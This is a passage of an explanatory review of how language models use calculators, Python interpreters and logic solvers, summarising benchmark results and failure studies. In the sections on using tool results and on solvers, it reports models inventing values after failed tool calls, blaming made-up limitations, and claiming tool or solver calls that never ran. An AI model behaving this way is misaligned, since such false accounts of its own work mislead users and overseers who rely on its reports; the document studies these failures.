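Toolformer scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of simple maths word problems, against 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. With calls switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. It used the calculator on 97.9% of questions across three maths tests, partly because Schick and colleagues let a call begin whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. On a test of factual knowledge, the same setting raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%. Toolformer's lasting contribution was its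 method for learning when to call a tool. It fell short of exact computation because the calculator rounded every result to two decimal places and the model could make only one call per question.

### Training with the interpreter in the loop

Reinforcement learning teaches a model by trial and error, rather than by example as prompts and filtered web text do. The model attempts a problem many times, software compares its final answers with the known answer, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If the model can run programs during these attempts, it can learn when a program is worth writing.

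To train ReTool, Feng and colleagues first took written solutions to maths problems, replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded any solution that ended in a wrong answer. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on these solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no extra reward for code that ran successfully, because they didn't want the model to write pointless programs to collect it. They also excluded the interpreter's output from the training signal, since the model doesn't need to learn to imitate it.

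Feng and colleagues tested the model on the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, the original model scored 26.7%. Reinforcement learning without an interpreter raised this to 40.0%, and training on worked examples that use an interpreter, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 40.9%. The model trained with both scored 67.0%. Each method alone added 13 to 14 points, and together they added 40. The combined model's lead was smaller on the 2025 problems, where the three trained versions scored 36.7%, 34.5% and 49.3%, in the same order. The scores are averages over 32 runs, which removes most of the random variation from the model's sampling, but with only 30 problems a year, each problem is worth more than three points.

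By the end of reinforcement learning, the model also wrote code for nearly 98% of the questions, and its programs were almost five times as long as before. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to about 6,000 because a few lines of code replaced pages of calculation.

ToRL (Xuefeng Li, Haoyang Zou and Pengfei Liu, 2025) leaves out the worked examples and applies reinforcement learning directly. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a ToRL model with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the model in ReTool. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the ToRL model scored 82.2% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.9%. On the 2025 AIME, they scored 27.9% and 1.1%.

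In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with an interpreter it hadn't been trained to use than with no interpreter. Its MATH-500 score dropped from 51.9% to 18.0%, and its average over seven tests from 27.2% to 19.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version's average also fell, but only by 1.5 points. An interpreter seems mainly to distract a model that hasn't learned to use it.

Skill at using code seems to carry over to subjects a model wasn't trained on. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained two models only on maths problems, then tested them on three benchmarks made up largely of science and other non-maths questions. The smaller model averaged 53.2%, against 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger one 62.0%, against 51.8%. But they report no model with the same amount of reinforcement learning and no interpreter, so some of the improvement may come from better general reasoning.

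### Lin and Xu's theorems

These experiments show that running code helps, and Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that it must. They start from the "invisible leash", the idea that rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning only changes how likely a model is to make each possible attempt, so training can't lead to attempts the original model could never have made.

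Let y be the complete text of one attempt at a problem x, including any tool output, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the model produces it. The model's support is the set of all y with p(y|x) > 0. A language model gives nearly every token some tiny probability, so this set contains almost any text one could write. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, the set of all y with p(y|x) ≥ ε for some small threshold ε. They claim that, for some problems and some ε, a model's empirical support is strictly smaller without tools than with them.

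The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that cryptographers often reason about. Given a new input, the box returns m random bits, and given the same input again, it returns the same bits. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's output for x. A model with access to the box just asks for it. A model without access has to guess all m bits, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y* is a successful attempt, then

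q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) · 2⁻ᵐ,

where p is the model with the tool and q is the model without it. Suppose the model with the tool produces y* half the time and m is 20. The model without it then produces y* about once in two million attempts, and any threshold between those two probabilities puts y* in one empirical support and not in the other.

This is correct for a random oracle, but a Python interpreter isn't one. The oracle's output follows no rule, so nobody can work it out, whereas Python follows rules that a model can carry out in writing. Even SHA-256, the hash function that Lin and Xu give as an approximation to the oracle, has a published procedure that a person could follow by hand. A model without tools can calculate 74,829 × 6,153 instead of guessing its nine digits, and the better models in Mohsenvand's test multiplied far longer numbers without any mistakes. The oracle argument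 fits a search engine or a database better, because those contain facts that a model can't recover by reasoning. Lin and Xu extend their argument to such tools in an appendix.

The other half of the proof, which has to show that the model with tools loses nothing, has a smaller gap. Lin and Xu point out that the model can always answer without calling the tool, so any text that the plain model might write remains possible. But that shows only that the text's probability stays above zero, not above ε. If a model writes code in half its attempts, it writes any particular prose solution less often, and the probability of some solutions may drop below ε.

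Lin and Xu's second argument is about length and is much closer to what happens in practice. They count all the tokens in the prompt, the model's own text, and the tool's input and output, and require the total for each attempt to stay within a budget B. They also group attempts by method, so a loop in Python and the same loop written out in words count as the same strategy. A strategy is in the model's feasible support if the model has some chance of carrying it out within the budget.

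If a problem requires checking every whole number up to N, a Python loop of two or three lines can do it, whether N is a hundred or ten million. A model working in words has to write out each check, and at ten tokens per check, ten million checks would take 100 million tokens. With the budget of 32,768 tokens that most models had in Mohsenvand's test, it would get through fewer than 3,300. The program uses a roughly constant number of tokens while the written version grows in proportion to N, so for any fixed budget there is an N beyond which only the program fits.

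Lin and Xu prove that for any budget, some problem size is too large, so a larger budget raises the limit without removing it. They state the theorem as though one problem size were too large for every budget, which can't be true because a big enough budget has room for any finite calculation.

A constant token count also requires a short problem statement. Lin and Xu give the example of solving a large system of linear equations with a single library call, but if the coefficients are in the prompt, the model usually has to copy them into the program, which takes more tokens for a larger system. Similarly, a program that adds two of Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit numbers contains all 2,000 digits, so it is shorter than written addition by some factor, but both grow linearly with the number of digits. Running code saves more on multiplication, because the schoolbook method needs 400 single-digit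 products for two 20-digit numbers, while the program only has to contain their 40 digits.

Neither proof shows that the model will write the right program. Feasible support requires only a probability above zero, so a model that writes the correct program once in a billion attempts would qualify. The budget also limits tokens but not running time, and a three-line program can easily take longer than a lifetime to finish.

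### What the experiments add

Experiments can test whether models write the right programs. Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems to teach Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, to use an interpreter. They compared the trained model with the plain Qwen3-8B on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The test sets were two years of the AIME and the 512 hardest suitable problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions.

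| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with code | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The columns for 256 attempts test the theory. If the interpreter only made the model more consistent, the text-only model should catch up given enough tries, and it doesn't. The AIME figures are weaker evidence than they look, because randomly guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 would find the answer within 256 tries about 23% of the time, and the 2024 gap is two problems out of 30. Omni-MATH is more persuasive, with 15.4% of the problems solvable only with code and 1.8% only without it. The model with code lost those few problems, as one might expect from the gap in the proof.

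A serious weakness of the comparison is that the model with code had reinforcement learning and the plain model didn't. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model in the same way, but they left it out of the pass@k comparison. In *PruneTIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B an interpreter without training it further, and it scored 62.1% on the 2024 AIME and 51.9% on the 2025 one, almost exactly the text-only scores in the table. The settings weren't identical, but it looks as if the interpreter alone didn't improve this model's scores, and the whole gain on a single attempt came from training with it. It's unclear how much of that gain training without the interpreter would also have produced. In ReTool, which used an older model, text-only training produced a little over a third of the improvement on the 2024 problems.

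Code appears to help even on problems that are not mostly calculation. Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1, for a purely abstract question, to 5, for one that a textbook algorithm solves directly. The model with code had its largest advantage on problems rated 4 or 5, but it also solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems rated 2.5 or below within 256 attempts. The ratings are one model's estimates, and there was no text-only trained model to compare against, so some of the gain on abstract problems might well come from reinforcement learning rather than code.

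One of their examples shows how a program can help with such problems. The question asks for how many pairs of whole numbers m and n up to 100 there is a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another that fits inside a certain circle. The model first reasoned in words until it had an equation in one unknown for each pair, m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1−x)/2) = π. It then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs, a search that would have been tedious to write out, and the program printed 940.

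The example also shows the limit of the guarantee. For each pair, the program checked whether the left side minus π changed sign between the ends of two intervals. A change of sign proves that a solution lies between them, but two solutions in the same interval produce no change. The interpreter guaranteed the number of pairs that passed this test, but whether that equals the number of polygons is a separate mathematical question.

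In another example, the model used code to explore. A simple case suggested that the answer to a problem about complex numbers was √3, so the model used Python to compute the roots of several other equations and look for counterexamples. It then gave an algebraic argument for the answer.

Running code more often doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers. Lin and Xu's model tended to reason in text for a long time and write code only near the end, so they tried to encourage earlier calls. Adding a bonus for early code to the reward ruined the training. Their method scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so when all of them are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out and only the bonus remains. About half of the correct attempts then count as failures because their code came later than average. A small, capped adjustment made after this comparison worked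 much better. The first program moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed the same.

### Who gets the credit

Some people regard the gains from running code as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argues that a model calling Python is a case of putting programs inside. He is answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told an audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus also quotes François Chollet, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who counts such systems as neurosymbolic, as does the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

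The results of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests when he says they settle the matter. In July 2025, the model scored 25.4% on this set of very hard academic questions without tools and 38.6% with them. But the tools included web search as well as code execution, as Scientific American noted in its report on the launch. The exam covers subjects as far from calculation as classics, so some of the 13-point gain surely came from looking things up.

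The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of rings between pegs according to fixed rules, shows what a model can gain from running code. Researchers at Apple found that models failed with eight rings when they couldn't use code, and another group got much better results by letting models such as OpenAI's o3 write programs. The shortest solution for eight rings has 255 moves, and each extra ring roughly doubles that, while the program stays the same length. This example illustrates Lin and Xu's argument about token use without relying on a random oracle or web search.

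ReTool's training never has to pass a learning signal through the interpreter, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, but that claim is hard to defend when applied to tool calls.

Another objection is that the gain comes from the model's learned skill at writing programs. Lin and Xu lean toward this view. They describe the model as learning to devise strategies that suit an interpreter, beyond handing over its arithmetic. Several experiments support them. Chen, Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts and interpreter with seven models, and the scores on GSM8K ranged from 8.2% to 76.3%. When they had Codex name its variables a, b and c instead of using meaningful names, its score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%, even though names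 make no difference to Python. Gao and colleagues found that chain of thought worked better than programs for an early OpenAI model that was poor at code.

But the interpreter matters a lot too. When Gao and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. The two contributions multiply more than they add, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

The two sides disagree about what to improve next. Marcus says that companies build the ability to use symbols into their systems "rather than learning it", and he concluded in 2026 that adding symbolic parts can achieve far more than making models larger. People did build the interpreter, but in ReTool the model learned when to call it and what code to write. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 40.9% to 67.0% with the same interpreter throughout. Python was already exact when Gao and colleagues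 connected it to Codex in 2022, and most of the improvement since then has come from models that are better at deciding what to use it for.

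## How do tool calls go wrong?

An exact tool helps only if the model calls it, gives it the right input and uses the result. A final score doesn't show which of these steps failed. A model that never calls the calculator and one that calls it and then writes down a different number both get the question wrong, but they need different fixes.

### Deciding whether to call

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these errors using 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 of which need a tool. The tools are stand-ins that return values Soni chose to differ from the ones a model probably remembers from training. If a model answers with a familiar share price instead of the one the tool returned, it evidently hasn't used the result. The other 250 questions are controls, which come with the same tools but need none.

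A set of fixed rules and two language models vote on a label for each answer. An answer to a question that needs a tool is either correct or falls under one of three kinds of failure:

- tool skipped, if no valid call ran;
- result ignored, if a call ran but the answer doesn't use the data;
- output fabricated, if the answer adds invented details that weren't in the tool's output.

On control questions, models fail mainly by making unnecessary tool calls. Soni tested 19 models, six of which appear below. All figures are percentages, and the last column is for the control questions.

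| Model | Correct | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

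Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have nearly the same total error, but almost all of Qwen's errors are skipped calls. When Qwen called a tool, it used the result correctly 99% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Getting Qwen to call tools more often might therefore fix nearly all of its errors, while GPT-5.4-Mini would still mishandle about 8% of results.

Llama-3.1-70B got 8.9% of the control questions right, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, got 98.0%. The Llama model called a tool on 76% of the questions that needed one and 78% of those that didn't, so its decision to call was almost unrelated to whether the question needed a tool. Newer models have overtaken all of these, and the exact rates will go out of date sooner than the kinds of failure.

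Some strong reasoning models fail to call tools when they need them. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 tasks that require information from real online tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool calls in 40% of the tasks it failed.

Skipping a tool call isn't always a mistake. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) offered models the small, single-purpose tools needed to solve each of a set of competition maths problems. GPT-5 called a tool on 3.9% of the questions and got 99.2% right, while Claude-4.6 called one on 65.6% and got 98.4% right. At that level of difficulty, a model that rarely makes mistakes loses little accuracy by working without tools.

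### Giving the tool the right input

Bandi and colleagues also had software diagnose about 6,900 failures. Models made no call in 10.5% of them, failed to recover from an error message in 10.3%, chose the wrong tool in 9.0% and sent malformed input in 6.9%. The other 63.3% had less to do with the calls themselves, because models misunderstood the task, stopped before they had enough information or combined correct results wrongly.

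A model that knows how to use a tool can still get the format of the call wrong. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that changing a tool's name from "search" to "google_search_tool" broke the calls of Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research. All of its attempts at a set of factual questions contained formatting errors, and it answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. Other models wrote sensible Python programs that didn't print the answer, so the interpreter returned nothing.

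Failed calls also seem to damage the reasoning that follows. Zhang and colleagues counted the calls that ended in an error message when Qwen3-8B attempted the 2024 AIME. Attempts with a correct final answer had 2.0 such calls on average, and attempts with a wrong one had 14.6. Harder problems could explain both the errors and the wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy, PruneTIR, that changes only how the runtime handles failed calls:

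1. When the model fixes a faulty program, the runtime deletes the failed versions from the text and keeps the working one.
2. If two further tries don't fix the program, the runtime deletes them all and has the model write a new call from the point before the error.
3. After two such restarts in a row, the runtime adds a prompt to reason without code for a while.

With the remedy, the model's score rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and its average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2. Much of the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously got stuck. At least 5% of attempts used all 50 permitted calls without the remedy, whereas 95% needed ten or fewer with it. Syntax errors also recurred less often, even though the model could no longer see its earlier mistakes.

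PruneTIR depends on error messages, and a program that runs smoothly but answers the wrong question doesn't produce one. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, give an example. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two three-digit rows add up to 999 and the three two-digit columns add up to 99. The model misread the second condition and required sums of single digits to total 99. Six digits can't add up to more than 54, so the program found no grids. The model tried twice more, got 0 each time and gave 0 as its answer. The correct answer is 45. (A solver that receives the wrong constraints fails just as quietly.)

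### Using the result

Models ignore some kinds of tool results more than others. In Soni's test, the median model, excluding the two Llama models, ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and company values conflict with figures a model has partly memorized. One small model, glm-4-9b, made no valid calls but still worded some answers as if a named tool had supplied the figures. A reader couldn't tell this from the answer, but the runtime's log would show that no valid call was made.

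In Soni's test, a model does well by trusting the tool over its memory. Models also need to notice when a tool returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked for exact values from fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance, and forced the model to call the right tool, but the call always failed. A signalled failure returned the status "error", and an unsignalled one returned the status "ok" but no usable value.

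An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning, or if it declined but blamed an invented rule or limitation. The table gives the rates under a typical prompt that tells the model to rely on the tool, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | error | 0.0 |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |
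| Empty result | ok | 8.1 |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0 |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6 |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3 |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |

The overall fabrication rate was 14.1%. The model reported every signalled failure, and most fabrications came from responses with faulty content where the value should be. The highest rates may overstate the danger, because repeating the faulty content also counts as fabrication, and an answer like "the balance is REDACTED" would mislead fewer people than an invented balance could.

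Sethi and colleagues then instructed the model to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED. This cut the dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructing the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, left the rate at 6.5%. The status line also worked with the standard prompts of three popular frameworks for building AI agents, although less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

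The main gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a correct result from an exact tool, because every call in the experiment failed.

Sethi and colleagues also propose, but didn't test, having the runtime turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones. This would be easy with an interpreter, which already reports crashes. When a program finishes without printing anything, the runtime could return a message saying so instead of an empty result.

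### What a call costs

Even successful tool calls take time, and running the program is often only part of the delay. As a model writes, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the earlier text. While the model waits for a tool, a busy server may clear that cache to make room for other users. If it does, the model has to process the entire text again when the result arrives.

Su and colleagues measure this cost in units of one input token. For each stretch of writing between tool calls, the cost is

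P + γ · P · W,

where P is the number of tokens already in the text, W is the number the model then writes, and γ is a constant that depends on the model and the hardware. For Qwen3-32B on a common type of data-centre chip, γ is 0.002. The total is the sum over all stretches.

Suppose a model uses 4,000 tokens to work out a 200-token question and 100 more to state the answer. The cost is 200 + 0.002 × 200 × 4,100 = 1,840. If the model writes a 100-token program to check its work before answering, and the interpreter returns 50 tokens, the text is then 4,350 tokens long. The stretch after the call costs 4,350 + 0.002 × 4,350 × 100 = 5,220, which brings the total to 7,060, nearly four times the cost without a call. If the model had instead written the program after only 200 tokens of reasoning, the two stretches would have cost 320 and 660, for a total of 980, which is less than the cost without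 a call.

In a test with 256 simultaneous requests, this measure tracked the model's running time closely (correlation 0.93), while the number of output tokens did not. The measure leaves out the tool's own running time and assumes that the cache is lost. If the server kept the cache, most of the 5,220 would disappear.

Su and colleagues identified four wasteful patterns and measured each one where it was most common, so the frequencies aren't typical of models in general.

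| Pattern | Model and test | Attempts affected | Cost compared with other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using code only to confirm an answer already worked out | Qwen3-235B, MATH-500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Mixing several kinds of tool | DeepSeek-V3.1, questions from many subjects | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Getting an error or no output, through lack of practice with the tool | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
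| Using the wrong format for calls | Tongyi DeepResearch, factual questions | 100% | no clean attempts to compare |

When exactness matters, it seems too harsh to call the first pattern waste, because a program that repeats a written calculation can catch a slip in it. Su and colleagues measured the resources these checks used but not how many answers they corrected. They also report that wrong answers tend to use more resources than right ones, but after they allowed for question difficulty, the correlation between resource use and correctness was only −0.04, too weak to be of much use.

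### Calling too little and calling too much

Fang and Sun trained models to call the interpreter only when they needed it. Their method, AdaTIR, gives the model sixteen attempts at each problem and treats the problem as easy if more than a fifth succeed. On easy problems, correct attempts lose some reward for each call. The method caps the penalty so that it can't outweigh the reward for being right, the problem that ruined Lin and Xu's attempt to encourage earlier code.

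A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty made 0.02 calls per question on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, compared with 0.83 for one trained without it, and its accuracy was 92.8% rather than 91.0%. On the 2024 AIME, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, calls fell from 1.44 to 1.02, but accuracy also fell, from 74.7% to 72.3%.

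The causes of the errors changed as well. The table gives the share of each model's errors, in per cent, that had each cause.

| Cause of error | GSM8K, no penalty | GSM8K, AdaTIR | AIME, no penalty | AIME, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing call | 32.8 | 91.6 | 8.1 | 26.5 |
| Tool-induced noise | 9.2 | 1.1 | 57.7 | 38.2 |
| Faulty reasoning | 58.0 | 7.4 | 34.2 | 35.3 |

Tool-induced noise occurs when an error message or unexpected output draws the model into repairing code and away from the question. Fang and Sun illustrate it with the grid problem, but there the interpreter's output was correct for the program it received, and the model had misread the question. Some of the "noise" is therefore a formalization error.

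The 91.6% is a share of errors, not of questions, and it excludes problems that both models got wrong. The model trained to call less made fewer mistakes on GSM8K overall, but a call might have prevented nearly all the mistakes that only it made.

A model can call a tool when it doesn't need one or fail to call one when it does, and Fang and Sun give an example of each. The model trained without the penalty wrote a program to multiply 4 by 2 in a question about a burning candle. The other example is a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and the player who takes the last token wins. A model had to count the starting sizes up to 2,024 that let the second player force a win. It worked through the first few sizes without code, made a mistake at three tokens and answered 1,620. A short loop would have found the correct answer, 809.

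In a made-up example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. Without a tool, it gets 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. With a tool, it gets 2% of each kind wrong, because it sometimes writes a faulty program or miscopies the result.

| When the model calls the tool | Calls | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 88 |
| On every question | 1,000 | 20 |
| On all the hard questions | 200 | 12 |
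| On three quarters of the hard questions | 150 | 31 |

Compared with the ideal policy, calling the tool on every question wastes 800 calls and adds 8 errors, while missing 50 useful calls adds 19 errors. Calling every time is the better of these two policies if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than about 77 calls, which is probably true for most invoices but not for most homework.

Over-calling is better than under-calling only if calls are reliable. If the model got 10% of questions wrong when it used the tool, calling every time would produce 100 wrong answers, more than never calling. Some models are in this position, as Qwen2.5-7B was before it learned to use an interpreter.

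### Narrow tools and general ones

A calculator accepts a couple of numbers and an operation, so the runtime can check the input before running it, and a faulty call produces at worst a wrong number. But long calculations need many calls. In one example, a model had to compute 2a + 3b for the complex numbers a = 2 − i and b = −1 + i, but Choi and colleagues had removed the tools meant for the job. The model treated the numbers as pairs and called a tool for adding pairs four times to reach 1 + i. The same calculation takes one short line in Python. Each extra call is another chance for the model to copy a number wrongly.

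A model with many narrow tools must also choose among them. When Choi and colleagues offered Llama3-8B only unsuitable tools, it called one on 93% of the questions and got 8% right.

An interpreter replaces all these tools with one. But it can run almost any instruction, so a faulty or ill-judged call can do much more than return a wrong number. It might delete files, or change something on another computer if the program can reach the internet. Most exact computation needs neither a network connection nor access to anyone's files, so a runtime can usually block both.

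## What do logic and constraint solvers add?

To use an interpreter, a model has to work out a procedure. That is easy when the question suggests one, as the question about screws does, but many questions only state conditions. A timetable problem might list which teachers can't work on Fridays and which classes need the lab, and leave the reader to find an arrangement that satisfies everything. A solver takes the conditions and does the search itself, so the model only has to translate them correctly.

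### Sat, unsat and unknown

A SAT solver picks a value for one true-or-false variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records the choices that led there so that it doesn't repeat them. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver extends this to formulas that also contain numbers, lists and other kinds of data. For example, given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, it finds x = 2 and y = 1.

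Both kinds of solver give one of three answers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that some values meet all the conditions, and the solver returns an example that anyone can check by substitution. "Unsat" means that no values meet them all. No single example can confirm this, but many solvers can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without an answer, often because it ran out of time.

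To check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a pipeline adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and runs the solver. If the solver returns unsat, the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion follows.

Suppose a company has two rules: every contractor holds a badge or has an escort, and nobody untrained holds a badge. Dana is an untrained contractor. Must she have an escort? The rules apply to everyone, but only Dana matters here, so four true-or-false variables are enough. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, puts each operator before the parts it connects, and `=>` means "if … then". After four lines that declare the variables, the problem looks like this:

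```
(assert (=> contractor (or badge escort)))
(assert (=> (not trained) (not badge)))
(assert contractor)
(assert (not trained))
(assert (not escort))
(check-sat)
```

The solver can reach its answer without guessing. Dana is untrained, so by the second rule she has no badge. A contractor without a badge must have an escort, which contradicts the last condition. The solver returns unsat, so Dana must have an escort.

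Suppose the model misreads the second rule as "nobody without a badge is trained" and writes `(=> (not badge) (not trained))`. The solver returns sat, with an example in which Dana is untrained, holds a badge and has no escort. The pipeline then reports that she doesn't necessarily need an escort. This is wrong, but there is no error message because the reversed rule is a well-formed formula. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists reversed conditions among its types of translation error, and takes that type from a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students. The solver's example could reveal the mistake, since it shows an untrained person with a badge, but only if someone compares it with the original rules.

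A sat answer doesn't show whether the opposite conclusion follows, so pipelines usually run a second test with the conclusion itself added. If that also returns sat, the premises don't settle the question. Contradictory premises make both tests return unsat, so every conclusion seems to follow. A careful pipeline therefore checks first that the premises are consistent.

### The 2023 pipelines

Three systems from 2023 established this approach. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's models to translate each question into one of four formal languages, depending on the type of problem, and sent the result to a matching solver. If the solver rejected the formulas, the system fell back on chain of thought. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sent every problem to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) translated questions into first-order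 logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists", and used the theorem prover Prover9. It made ten translations of each question and took the most common verdict.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Software generated the questions in PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, while experts wrote those in FOLIO in natural English. LogicalDeduction contains questions about the order of objects, the LSAT questions are logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and GSM-Sys contains school word problems that lead to systems of equations.

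| System and model | Test | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| SatLM, Codex | GSM-Sys | 46.5 | 69.4 |
| SatLM, Codex | LSAT | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| SatLM, Codex | ProofWriter | 80.1 | 99.7 |
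| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | about 72 | 98.3 |

The three groups chose their questions differently, so scores on the same test aren't directly comparable between systems. Logic-LM's LSAT score also comes only partly from the solver, because just 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran and chain of thought answered the other questions.

In SatLM's arithmetic tests, a solver beat a Python interpreter on problems with simultaneous equations. On GSM8K, Codex scored 72.7% when it wrote Python programs and 71.8% when it wrote constraints for the solver. On GSM-Sys, which contains only such problems, programs scored 43.4% and constraints 69.4%. Most school problems suggest an order of steps that a program can follow. To write a program for simultaneous equations, the model first had to rearrange them itself, and it often made mistakes.

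Olausson and colleagues tested whether the prover mattered by having the models write formulas and then judge the conclusion themselves. The models did no better this way than when they answered directly. The prover also helped with longer proofs. On ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought did no better than guessing on proofs of more than one step, but with Prover9 it was almost perfect on proofs of up to five steps.

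The prover didn't help GPT-4 on FOLIO, and the small difference could be due to chance. English leaves a lot implicit, and translations into formulas can miss it. In one question, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The formulas never stated that Harry was a person, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. Another translation turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover couldn't derive that the man was German. Chain of thought made other mistakes, such as inferring A from "if A then B" and B. LINC answered "true" or "false" less often than chain of thought, but those answers were more often correct.

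### Do newer models still need a solver?

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the hard puzzles with chain of thought, and 62.1% when it wrote constraints in Python after seeing one worked example that translated a problem sentence by sentence. Without the example, it solved 26.5%, because it tended to write its own step-by-step search instead of stating the clues as constraints.

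On EntailmentBank, which tests chains of inference in ordinary English, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought but 27.4% with a solver, for which it translated the questions into Prolog, a logic programming language. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem has many combinations to search and little unstated knowledge.

GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, which is a model trained to write long working before it answers. Reasoning models can solve harder problems without a solver, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still found a level of difficulty at which they failed. In *SATQuest* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini had the best score, 56%, and accuracy fell as problems required more decisions from a solver. On the hardest problems, models often reported solver calls that had never happened. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models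 failed at SAT problems from the third level of difficulty up, but GPT-5 Pro made no mistakes up to the sixth. Newer models have probably raised the threshold again.

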